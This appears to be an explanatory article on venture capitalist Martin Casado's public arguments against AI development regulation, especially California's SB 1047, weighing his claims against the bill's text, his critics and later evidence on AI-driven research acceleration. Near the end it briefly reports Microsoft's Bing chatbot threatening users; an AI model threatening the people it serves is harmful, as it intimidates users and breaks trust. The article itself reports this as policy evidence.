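# Martin Casado's podcast appearances and talks on AI regulation

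## Casado, SB 1047 and where he spoke

Martin Casado is a computer scientist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. From 2023 to 2026 he argued against laws on how companies build AI models, in podcasts, conference talks and a written statement to the US Senate. He mainly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

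Casado does not oppose all rules. He distinguishes regulating how people use AI, such as for fraud, from regulating its development, which covers how companies train, test or release models, regardless of how anyone later uses them. He also wants lawmakers to establish AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with search engines, the internet and ordinary software, before they write new law.

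Casado argues as an engineer of large computer systems, and most of his examples come from his own career. According to his a16z biography page, *Martin Casado*, he started at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where he ran large simulations for the Department of Defense and then worked with the intelligence community on networking and cybersecurity. At Stanford he helped pioneer software-defined networking, which moves control of a network from individual devices into software. He co-founded Nicira, a networking company that VMware bought for $1.26 billion in 2012. He joined a16z in 2016 and leads its infrastructure investing.

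He also has money at stake. In August 2024 a16z (2024) told the bill's author that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Casado sits on the boards of several AI companies, including Cursor and World Labs, and said in Cognitive Revolution's interview *AI Safety Regulations* that a16z "probably" had the largest portfolio of such companies. When a podcast host asked whether a $100 million cut-off would spare startups, he called his own answer "fairly biased" because he works with private companies that plan training runs of that size.

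### What the bill would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 around a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at market prices. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, would have brought a company under the law only if it started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year.

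Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, redacted where necessary. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model under little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar severity. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor each year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

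SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This gave the bill its own marginal-risk test, but the test would have applied case by case once the law was in force, whereas Casado wanted the added risk shown before any law was passed.

The most disputed part was developer liability, the legal responsibility of a model's maker for harm that others cause with it. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and a developer was liable for a catastrophe only if it had broken one of its duties. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the penalty for a first violation could reach about $10 million. The Attorney General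 could also seek damages and court orders.

Earlier drafts of the bill were harsher. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed Wiener's August 2024 changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications and a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He replaced "reasonable assurance" against harm with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or threatened it imminently. The amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

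Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it singled out models by cost and size, though smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Casado had made the first point in almost the same way, but Newsom did not accept the rest of Casado's case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wrote "I disagree" to those who saw no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might well be warranted. By December, Casado was saying he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate, Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*.

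### The statement to the Senate, December 2023

Casado had set out his position before Wiener introduced the bill. On 6 December 2023 the US Senate held an AI Insight Forum on risk and "doomsday scenarios", one of a series of meetings with outside experts. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) listed the great risks as "doomerism", restrictions on open models, and the loss of America's lead over China. By doomerism he meant the claim that AI will end humanity, which he thought people made with "minimal or no data". He feared that it would cause panic and bad rules, and draw attention away from cybersecurity and consumer data protection.

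Most of the statement is about open models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. Casado usually calls them "open source". He argued that outside scrutiny makes these models safer, that they keep a few large corporations from controlling AI, and that academics who cannot afford to train large models depend on open ones.

The safety argument is the weakest of these. Programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Casado dealt with this by asserting that recent advances had "solved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model gives the answers it does. They had not, and researchers still cannot explain those answers reliably. The points about competition and academic access don't depend on that claim.

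Casado mostly wanted restraint from Congress: debate based on evidence, no ban on open models, and no licensing, which he expected large incumbents to exploit against startups. He named cybersecurity and consumer data as the real problems but proposed no rule for either.

### The discussion with Aarthi and Sriram

In August 2024 Casado discussed SB 1047 for almost an hour with Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan on the podcast they host together. Krishnan, his colleague at a16z, said at the start that he thought the bill was harmful but would try to present the other side's arguments. He posted the transcript, *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, within minutes of the Assembly vote and noted that they had recorded the episode the week before. The vote took place on 28 August, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the count as 49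 to 15.

There was only one episode. It can look like two because the podcast directory Metacast carries a description by Sriram and Aarthi in which the Assembly vote is still to come. But the chapter titles and times match almost word for word, and the sentence about the coming vote repeats one that a16z had published in June.

Casado said the bill came from California's wish to be "the EU when it comes to tech policy". He said the state copied an executive order by President Biden and continued after Washington had softened its position, and that the bill was kept "pretty secret until pretty late in process". The secrecy claim is wrong, because Wiener had published a detailed outline to collect comments in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill.

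Asked who was behind it, Casado used the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which he credited to Marc Andreessen, a founder of a16z. The phrase refers to American Prohibition, when preachers supported a ban on alcohol out of conviction and smugglers profited from it. Casado's Baptists were people who sincerely fear extinction from AI. He traced their ideas to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that predates today's language models, and their money to wealthy donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. He said some of that money went to the Center for AI Safety, which is run by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks.

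Casado had more trouble identifying the bootleggers, those who stood to gain from the law. He moved on to Wiener, whom he admired on housing but considered out of his depth on AI, and only much later named Anthropic, an AI developer that spends heavily on safety, as a company that might gain. He argued that if the law required best practice, courts would treat Anthropic's practice as the standard and hold poorer rivals liable for falling short.

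This argument has some merit. Under the final text, a court could consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior to those of developers with comparable models, though that factor was not conclusive. But the argument poorly describes who wanted the bill. Casado himself described Anthropic's support as lukewarm and noted that OpenAI was opposed, and a16z had told Wiener that "nearly every major developer and investor" objected.

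Krishnan asked why startups should care about a law that applied only to the biggest spenders. Casado replied that large companies such as Meta and Google release software and models that everyone else builds on. If the law gave those companies reporting duties and uncertain liability, he argued, they would release less, which would hurt startups and academics even if the law never applied to them directly. He pointed to Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, had raised the same worry about open models in a 7 August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

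The bill's text gives this fear some support. It required a developer to test for the danger that others would modify its model, and the developer could be liable if the model materially enabled a catastrophe. That burden is heavier for a company that publishes its weights, because it can't monitor or recall the copies. Casado thought it arguable that Meta would have stopped releasing models, but that is a guess about what its lawyers would have advised.

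Elsewhere he described the bill loosely. He said a state entity would audit the models, but the developer would have hired a private auditor. He compared the threshold to "size limits" on computing in the 1990s, though the bill set no cap. He said the industry had caught up with the 10^26 operations in Biden's order "within a year and a half", but the order was ten months old at the time. Wiener had written in July that no publicly released model had reached that figure, and the models that a16z listed in August were above the lower threshold for fine-tuning.

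Krishnan also suggested that the largest models are the most capable, and asked why not play it safe with those. This is a form of the precautionary principle, the view that a possible grave harm can justify restrictions before anyone has shown the harm. Casado answered that a model's size has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. He said a general model averages over its data, while someone could spend a million dollars training a small model on classified information and get something far worse. His example is a good reason to think a size threshold misses some dangerous models, but it doesn't show that the largest ones are safe.

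When Ramamurthy asked what he would do instead, Casado said he would fund research on marginal risk and, if that took too long, regulate applications such as deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and the leaking of personal data. None of these is the kind of mass-casualty event the bill addressed.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener had already answered many of these claims. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator, answering their objections one by one (*Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener, 2024). On the a16z side, he was responding mainly to Anjney Midha, another general partner, and not to Casado. The two are easy to mix up because a16z released its own podcast about the bill that June, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024). Midha speaks in that episode with the editor Derrick Harris, and Casado does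 not appear.

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited version of the conversation, Midha (2024) went further than Casado later did, saying that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes and would risk jail. The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed the first claim in *Lies and deception*, pointing out that the draft bill asked only for reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty. On jail, Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and that a wrong prediction about a model is not a lie. The firm's lawyers answered that officers would still have to swear to vague estimates of risk. Wiener removed the perjury clause two weeks later.

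He also denied that the bill created a new danger for startups. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, he wrote, whereas his bill allowed only the Attorney General to sue, and only over the largest models. In its August letter, a16z countered that contracts usually block negligence claims against software makers. But the rule it cited concerns purely economic loss, and the bill was chiefly about deaths and destruction. The firm had a stronger argument about the word "startup", because some young companies raise more than $100 million to train models, and the bill had no exemption for them.

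Wiener responded to the charge that the threshold was arbitrary by saying it was meant to exclude models that testing had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. That is a more modest claim than the one Casado attacked, that size measures danger. Wiener also insisted that the shutdown duty for open models ended once they left their developer's control. The firm read the July draft differently, but the final text limits the duty to models "controlled by a developer".

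### The appearances

- **6 December 2023:** Senate AI Insight Forum, written statement; no opposing voice in the document.
- **March 2024:** a16z's American Dynamism Summit, on stage, where Casado (2024), in *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*, put the questions to a senator who also favours open innovation.
- **28 June 2024:** Cognitive Revolution, podcast interview; the host, Nathan Labenz, disagreed with him about where AI was heading.
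- **28 August 2024:** Aarthi and Sriram, podcast; Krishnan argued the other side but shared Casado's view of the bill.
- **Autumn 2024:** conference talks on marginal risk, before live audiences.
- **December 2024:** Fortune Brainstorm AI, on stage with the Berkeley researcher Dawn Song, whom he had cited in August as wanting research before policy.
- **15 August 2025:** a16z podcast with Midha, an ally; the date is from getAbstract's *The State of American AI Policy* (2025).
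- **20 January 2026:** a16z podcast, dated in Metacast's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026); all three speakers work for a16z and none opposed him.

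## Whether AI is different in kind from other software

Casado's June 2024 interview with Nathan Labenz on Cognitive Revolution is his longest known exchange with a host who disagreed with him. Labenz had planned to briefly compare how they saw AI and then discuss rules for developers. The comparison took the first hour because both men's policy views depended on how powerful they expected AI to become.

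Casado expected AI to remain a useful tool. He said it had made steady progress for about 80 years, and he foresaw no "step change" that would alter the nature of computers or software. Labenz answered that a model can improve smoothly and still become useful suddenly, once it is good enough to do a whole job. Casado accepted that such thresholds exist, but thought people read too much into them. When he was a doctoral student at Stanford, a team there won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, and people around him thought robotaxis were a nearly solved problem. He said that after 20 years and about $100 billion in spending, the unit economics of self-driving were still three times worse than Uber's.

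In his introduction to the episode, Labenz said that he reasoned from what current models can do and how they work internally, and that he thought Casado relied more on historical examples and the complexity of the world.

### The heavy tail

Casado's first premise was that the world is heavy-tailed, meaning that most distinct cases a system must handle are rare. He gave Google searches as an example. Perhaps 90 percent of searches are for common queries, but most of the different queries people type are rare.

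Casado gave the example of a startup that offers a chatbot that answers 90 percent of a company's IT tickets. The buyer concludes that 90 percent of the work will disappear, but then finds that 85 percent of those answers are password resets, which the company could have automated anyway. Out of 1,000 tickets, the bot closes 900, but only 135 of those are anything other than a password reset. Casado said people would still have to handle half of the kinds of problems.

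Labenz largely agreed with this as a description of 2024. He was telling his own audiences that the best models were close to experts on routine tasks and well short of them elsewhere. But the example can't show how much of the tail a better model will handle. Casado admitted that nobody was close to knowing how heavy-tailed the work of language models is, or how much of the tail they can handle. He therefore based his expectation of slow progress on the record of self-driving cars and earlier chatbots, which is weak evidence about a system built in a different way.

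Labenz asked whether an AI assistant in 2027 could book a flight and a hotel from an event invitation. Casado guessed that such agents would get "80% there" and that people would then redesign websites to suit the agents. He compared this to farming, where it is easier to plant strawberries in neat rows with visual markers than to build a machine that can pick them anywhere.

### What models learn from data

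The second premise was "distribution in, distribution out", meaning that a model reproduces the patterns in its training data. Casado described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a kind of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging the known values near it. The method is therefore less accurate where data are sparse. He also cited work by Vishal Misra of Columbia University, who had shown that a model uses new material in a prompt to revise an earlier estimate, much as Bayesian statistics does. Casado said both processes can produce something new, but only within limits that mathematicians already understand.

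Casado thought text made models look cleverer than they are. Over thousands of years, people have divided a messy world into concepts such as "rock" and "tree". He argued that this was the hard part, and that it left text full of structure a model can pick up without learning anything about the world the text describes.

Labenz replied with an example where people had not done that work first. The Arc Institute, a biology research centre, had trained a model called Evo to predict the next letter in the DNA of bacteria and of the viruses that infect them. Researchers then altered a gene and checked how confidently the model predicted the DNA that followed. If its confidence fell sharply, they inferred that the gene was essential to the organism, though nobody had labelled the essential genes for the model. Labenz expected larger biology models to reveal interactions between genes and proteins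 still unknown to scientists, and asked whether that would count as looking at the world and finding the right concepts.

Casado had named forming concepts from the world as the thing people can do and language models can't. Minutes later, after the biology example, he said he fully expected models to do it "for specialized subdomains". He saw this as the next stage of scientific simulation. Engineers had long measured how materials behave under heat and pressure, and used the results to predict what happens when an airplane hits a building. His claim was now only that no single model would form such concepts across many domains. Labenz noticed the shift and asked what would stop a developer from putting text, images, biology and weather data into one model. Casado answered that a language model could call on a biology model as a tool, which in his view changed nothing, though it might matter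 a great deal to someone worried about what the combined system could do.

### Simulation and action

Casado based his view of AI's limits on his years of running physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore. Even when scientists know all the rules of a complex system, he said, they often lack the computing power to predict it. For example, if a dense liquid sits on top of a lighter one, a small disturbance makes the two mix in turbulent plumes, an effect of the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. Physicists know roughly what the plumes will look like but can't predict their details. An AI model has to find the rules as well as apply them, so he expected it to be less efficient than a program written for the purpose. He said he would change his mind if AI could simulate such systems for longer than ordinary software can.

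Labenz thought this was the wrong test. He said people look at their surroundings, remember what they just did and choose a next step, all without simulating the universe, and how well they do in life depends on how good those choices are. An AI that chose better than he did would, he argued, be powerful without predicting turbulence, and he would then want safeguards. Casado replied that anything acting in the physical world has to simulate it, since it must know what happens if someone throws a rock at it. Anything else, he said, would be acting only in language, where he saw no sign that models would be good at new things.

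Labenz makes the stronger argument here. Limits on computing apply to human brains too, so they can't show that machines will stop at or below the human level. One of Casado's examples also weakens his case. In 1999 he worked on an IBM project meant to calculate how proteins fold from the basic forces of physics, given a big enough computer. In his introduction, Labenz cited later AI models of protein folding as evidence that a system can take drastic shortcuts around full simulation. He called the scope for such shortcuts a key question between them. He also conceded that no general model yet had a reliable picture of the world, and that he couldn't prove one ever would.

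### The internet as a precedent

Casado argued that the early internet had given lawmakers much better reasons for alarm than AI did. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, had knocked out many computers. Later attacks disrupted hospitals. Defence planners worried that the countries that relied most on the network were also the most exposed to attack through it, a problem they called asymmetry. After years of debate, he said, the conclusion was to regulate applications and industries: "You don't regulate the math and the computer science." He wanted the same for AI unless someone could show it was fundamentally different.

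Labenz suggested that AI is different because developers train these models rather than engineer them piece by piece, so they generally don't know what a model will be able to do, even when they release it. Casado said this was true of every large system he had worked on. He gave the example of the internet, whose protocol designers feared that computers would all back off from a busy network and then all return at once, which might bring it down. He added that nobody could predict how the internet would affect children or businesses.

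That is a fair answer to the claim that unpredictability is new, but it is hard to reconcile with what he said twenty minutes later, when he called AI a technology whose properties "we actually understand". Perhaps he meant that engineers know a model's mathematical limits but not its social effects. Labenz was asking what a finished model can do, which falls between the two. A developer who knows that a model performs a form of averaging still doesn't know whether it can write a working cyberattack.

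Whether the internet is a useful precedent also depends on the point in dispute. The policy that suited the internet is a sensible place to start if AI is another general-purpose technology like it, but the internet's history is little guide if AI may come to act more effectively than people, as Labenz feared. Casado cited cars, aircraft and medical devices to show that governments already regulate software. Labenz noted that makers of those products must test them against a standard, and that AI had no comparable standards.

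### CRISPR and gene drives

Casado also compared AI to CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. He said CRISPR could alter the human genome in ways that pass to children, yet scientists mostly policed themselves, studied it and ended up with something very useful. He found it absurd to restrict computer programs, which don't edit genes, more tightly than CRISPR. He left out that many countries forbid people to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which is how such changes would reach the next generation.

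"I wish I was so confident," Labenz said, and brought up gene drives. A gene drive uses CRISPR to copy itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit it, and it can spread through a whole population. The only known way to stop one is to release another. Ordinary CRISPR makes a single edit, whereas a gene drive keeps copying itself, and Labenz said "that difference is everything". He thought the argument over AI likewise depended on how powerful people expected it to get.

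Casado agreed about gene drives. He said he had worked in the nuclear weapons programme and was "all for" treating a mechanism differently if someone identified one with massive destructive power. Nuclear chain reactions and biological replication grow exponentially, but he claimed that computer systems had never done so and that there was no evidence they would. He mentioned studies arguing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI, was theoretically impossible. He said "we could have the conversation" if there were "even a shred of evidence" to the contrary.

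This is Casado's most important concession, because it turns a disagreement about the nature of AI into one about evidence. But he was wrong that exponential growth was unknown in computing. The Morris worm, which he had described half an hour earlier, spread exponentially, with each infected machine infecting others.

### His forecasts in late 2026

Mathematical results from an internal OpenAI model count against Casado's 2024 claim that language models give "the average response" to be found in their data, since no average of existing texts contains the proof of an open problem. OpenAI released the results on 6 October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI also lists advances on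 long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute.

Casado has a partial defence, because he said in the interview that AI gets very good in areas where fixed axioms narrow the search, and mathematics is the clearest case. He also imagined AI completing a unified theory of physics, and called that "just another app". The proofs are therefore evidence against his account of how models work, but they don't show that AI works equally well in areas without fixed axioms.

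He was more careful about office work. He said he had not yet seen a general AI knowledge worker among the companies he reviewed, but "maybe it'll happen". The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI, the paper estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

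These agents already do much more than the chatbots Casado had in mind, and they improved fast, but their results are as uneven as he would have predicted. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Casado's help-desk warning also applies to the headline figure, because the share of tasks the agents finished is little indication of how many kinds of task they can do.

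#### Self-improvement

The evidence has moved furthest from what Casado said on this point. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's summary, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes.

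Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would mean. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimated two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She then raised the estimate to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

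Her simple extrapolation, in which each speed-up feeds the next, leads to superintelligence within a year, but that is much less certain than the doubling. The difficulty of finding new ideas could flatten the curve, and Casado has always expected a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. Still, he asked only for a shred of evidence, not proof of a runaway process, and METR's finding is a good deal more than a shred. By his own standard, it is time to discuss self-improvement, though whether it would be destructive is a separate question.

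#### Leaders and followers

Casado made a stronger argument about competition, saying that AI has a "perverse economy of scale". Each further gain costs the leader perhaps ten times as much as the last, while followers can use the leader's model to help train their own. He compared the companies to the runners in Zeno's paradox, where the one behind keeps closing the gap but never draws level. Labenz objected that a leader's models might eventually earn enough for it to outspend everyone and pull away.

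Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured part of this. For each major open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

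So followers do stay close, as Casado said they would, but the gap shows no steady trend towards closing. Its size depends on the test. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. If the leaders are speeding up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability. Labenz's point about money also remains unresolved. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term contest as more about economics than technical ability.

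Near the end Casado offered to bet a dollar that the market would be "relatively fragmented" in two years (June 2026), with no clear leader holding 80 percent. He was very probably right about the 80 percent, since the newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models. But he had also predicted "massive" fragmentation, and four main providers look more like the small group at the top that Labenz expected. The two men ended the recording without writing the terms of the bet or settling whether "the market" meant revenue, users or something else.

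Several of his other forecasts are too vague to score. Saying AI agents are "80% there" is meaningless without specifying 80 percent of what, as his own help-desk example shows. He didn't say when or at what level the sigmoid would flatten, and Labenz had pointed out that a curve can flatten and still end up far above human ability. Casado's broadest claim, that AI won't change the nature of software, is also too vague. He described even a machine that completed physics as one more application, so it is unclear what result would have counted against him.

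## Marginal risk as the condition for new rules

Casado says lawmakers should write new kinds of rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk. He made this his central argument in autumn 2024, after the veto of SB 1047.

### The argument and its key term

The written version is Casado's *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), a Fortune essay of 14 December 2024 whose full headline asks for AI policy based on evidence. The argument has four steps:

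1. Laws and policies that governments have developed over decades already apply to every computer system, including AI.
2. Lawmakers should depart from them only to deal with a risk that is new.
3. Nobody has yet established what that new risk is for AI.
4. New kinds of rules for AI are therefore premature.

Most of the dispute is about the second step, which Casado defended at more length on the a16z podcast in January 2026. In Metacast's transcript, he calls existing policy an "equilibrium" that balances innovation against safety, and what good people can do with computers against what bad people can. He thought anyone wanting to disturb that balance needed a better reason than "maybe it's dangerous". A rule written without understanding the risk might miss the harm or make it worse, and might hold back medicine or cyber defence.

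Marginal risk usually refers to an amount of added harm, but in the essay Casado defined it as "a new class of risk" that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy". If AI made online fraud ten times as common, that would be a large marginal risk in the usual sense and perhaps none in Casado's, since fraud is an old class of harm and already illegal. His definition also assumes part of what he needs to show, because a risk counts only if it calls for a big change in policy, and he and his opponents disagree about whether AI calls for one.

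He also moved between saying that nobody had measured an added risk and saying that there was none. In the essay, he wrote that discussion of AI's marginal risk was "still very much based on research questions and hypotheticals", and two paragraphs later that "AI appears to be tremendously safe". The first statement doesn't support the second, because research could still find an added risk.

He did offer some evidence, saying that many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". He also said that deepfakes had not swung the 2024 presidential election. These are fair examples of exaggerated fears, but they concern the models of 2024 and earlier. He also cited cars that drive more safely than people and systems that diagnose better than doctors,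 but these are benefits of specialised systems and have little bearing on whether a general model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Three conference talks

Casado made the argument at three events before the essay appeared. In October he spoke at WSJ Tech Live with Jason Dean, the Wall Street Journal's global tech editor. According to the summary of the newspaper's podcast *U.S. AI Policy Is in a ‘Dangerous Place’ Says VC Martin Casado* (2024), he said concrete risks from the AI boom "haven't materialized".

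Taken literally, that claim was wrong, and Casado knew of counterexamples, such as deepfakes, which he had suggested in August should be regulated. He probably meant catastrophes of the kind SB 1047 addressed, and none of those had happened. But the bill's supporters were worried about models that did not exist yet.

At TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference in San Francisco, he asked in late October how AI today differs from someone using Google. If lawmakers can't describe the difference, he argued, they can't write a policy for it. Yatta's *TechCrunch Disrupt 2024 highlights* (2024), an account by attendees who shared his views, reports that he also conceded that SB 1047, for all its flaws, had forced the issue and started a substantial academic discussion that had been missing. This concession is in tension with his demand that evidence come first, because if a bill that never became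 law set researchers to work, then proposing rules is one way to get evidence.

The last of the three was Fortune Brainstorm AI on 10 December, where he appeared with Dawn Song. Fortune's *Brainstorm AI 2024* (2024) lists a recording of nearly 20 minutes. Song did not argue against him and said, "There's a madness about AI regulation." She counted 120 federal proposals in the past year and another 600 in 45 states.

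Brice reported that Casado called SB 1047 the worst of them because of its developer liability, which he feared would amount to policing software developers. "Maybe it's something worth doing with AI, maybe," Casado said, but it would break with 30 to 40 years of policy. He was more cautious here than in the essay he published four days later.

He also said he had tired of leading the debate, as he had done over SB 1047. He considered himself biased as a venture capitalist, so he thought he "should be a voice" in the conversation but should not drive it. He hoped academics and technologists would now advise policymakers.

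### The social media objection

At Disrupt, Casado's audience said that people had recognised the harms of social media too late, and that waiting for evidence about AI could repeat the mistake.

Casado replied that if lawmakers had got social media wrong, they should fix social media. They should, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the audience had offered social media as an example of what happens when lawmakers wait.

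The point came up again in January 2026, when Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, told Casado that some people thought "wait and see" had already failed with social media. This time Casado said that social media was a use of the internet, and asked whether anyone would give up the entire internet because of it. He accepted that children, and perhaps political systems, might need protection. He also accepted that lawmakers might have been "not aggressive enough", as long as that meant regulating the use more aggressively.

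This helps lawmakers decide where to put a rule but not when to adopt it. Someone can agree that social media was a use of the internet and still think governments acted ten years too late. The choice between keeping and giving up the internet is also a poor analogy for the AI debate, or at least for SB 1047, which would not have banned research.

Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, spoke more directly about timing. He called it "kind of a fairy tale" to think that anyone at the start of the internet could have foreseen how people would use and misuse social media, and asked what a lawmaker would have regulated in 1998. He said risks are too hard to manage in the abstract, so governments have to deal with them as they emerge.

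Ramaswamy is right that a detailed code for social media written in 1998 would probably have been useless. But his approach means that some people suffer the harm before anyone writes the rule. That may be acceptable when a later law can limit or repair the harm, but it is much harder to accept for mass deaths or an attack on critical infrastructure, where the first case may be a disaster.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned at the time of his veto, uses the example of the internet to argue nearly the opposite. It says that early choices about a technology's design and governance can determine how it develops for a long time, and recommends assessing risks early so that safety can influence those choices. On this view, waiting also has drawbacks, because companies keep building and their customers come to depend on what they build.

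### What Song's proposal asks for

On stage and in print, Casado cited *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a proposal by Song and 16 other researchers (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), as expert support for his position. The researchers do agree with him on a good deal. They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, and that researchers should measure AI's risks against those of existing technologies such as search engines. They also saw no solid evidence for the compute thresholds that American and European policymakers had chosen.

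They did not want lawmakers to sit still until the evidence arrived, however. They expected "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future, and wanted rules that would help people see the danger coming:

- **Transparency:** requirements for advanced models, possibly with a public or official registry. The authors left open exactly what developers should report, but mentioned model size, training data, test results, and incidents such as theft of a model.
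- **Early warning:** tests for dangerous capabilities in the laboratory, followed by monitoring and reports of misuse after release.
- **A conditional plan:** a blueprint that matches possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses.

The cleverest part is the conditional plan, which lets two people who disagree about how likely AI is to enable a large cyberattack agree in advance on what to do if a model shows that it can carry one out. Casado has never offered anything so definite. He asks for an understanding of marginal risk but doesn't say how to measure it or how much of it would justify which rule.

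Casado also leaves out half of the proposal, the transparency requirements for advanced models. These are rules on development, because they apply however the model is later used. In his essay he called for "real, thorough research on marginal risk", but he didn't call for requiring developers to supply what the researchers would need. SB 1047's incident reports and published safety protocols were closer to what Song and her colleagues wanted than Casado's position was, though people who wanted strong evidence for highly committal policy would understandably hesitate over the bill's liability provisions.

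### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote Casado's essay as an example of the view they oppose. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that requiring too much evidence before acting makes that evidence harder to get.

They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They argue that uncertainty about AI may be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce information. They list 15 goals, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count,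 the United States had fully met one of these goals as of February 2025, by having a government AI institute.

They argue in part that the available evidence is skewed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers couldn't learn from it. They also point out that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes had led engineers to neglect warnings. Casado's remark about GPT-2 and its successors also relies on a good record.

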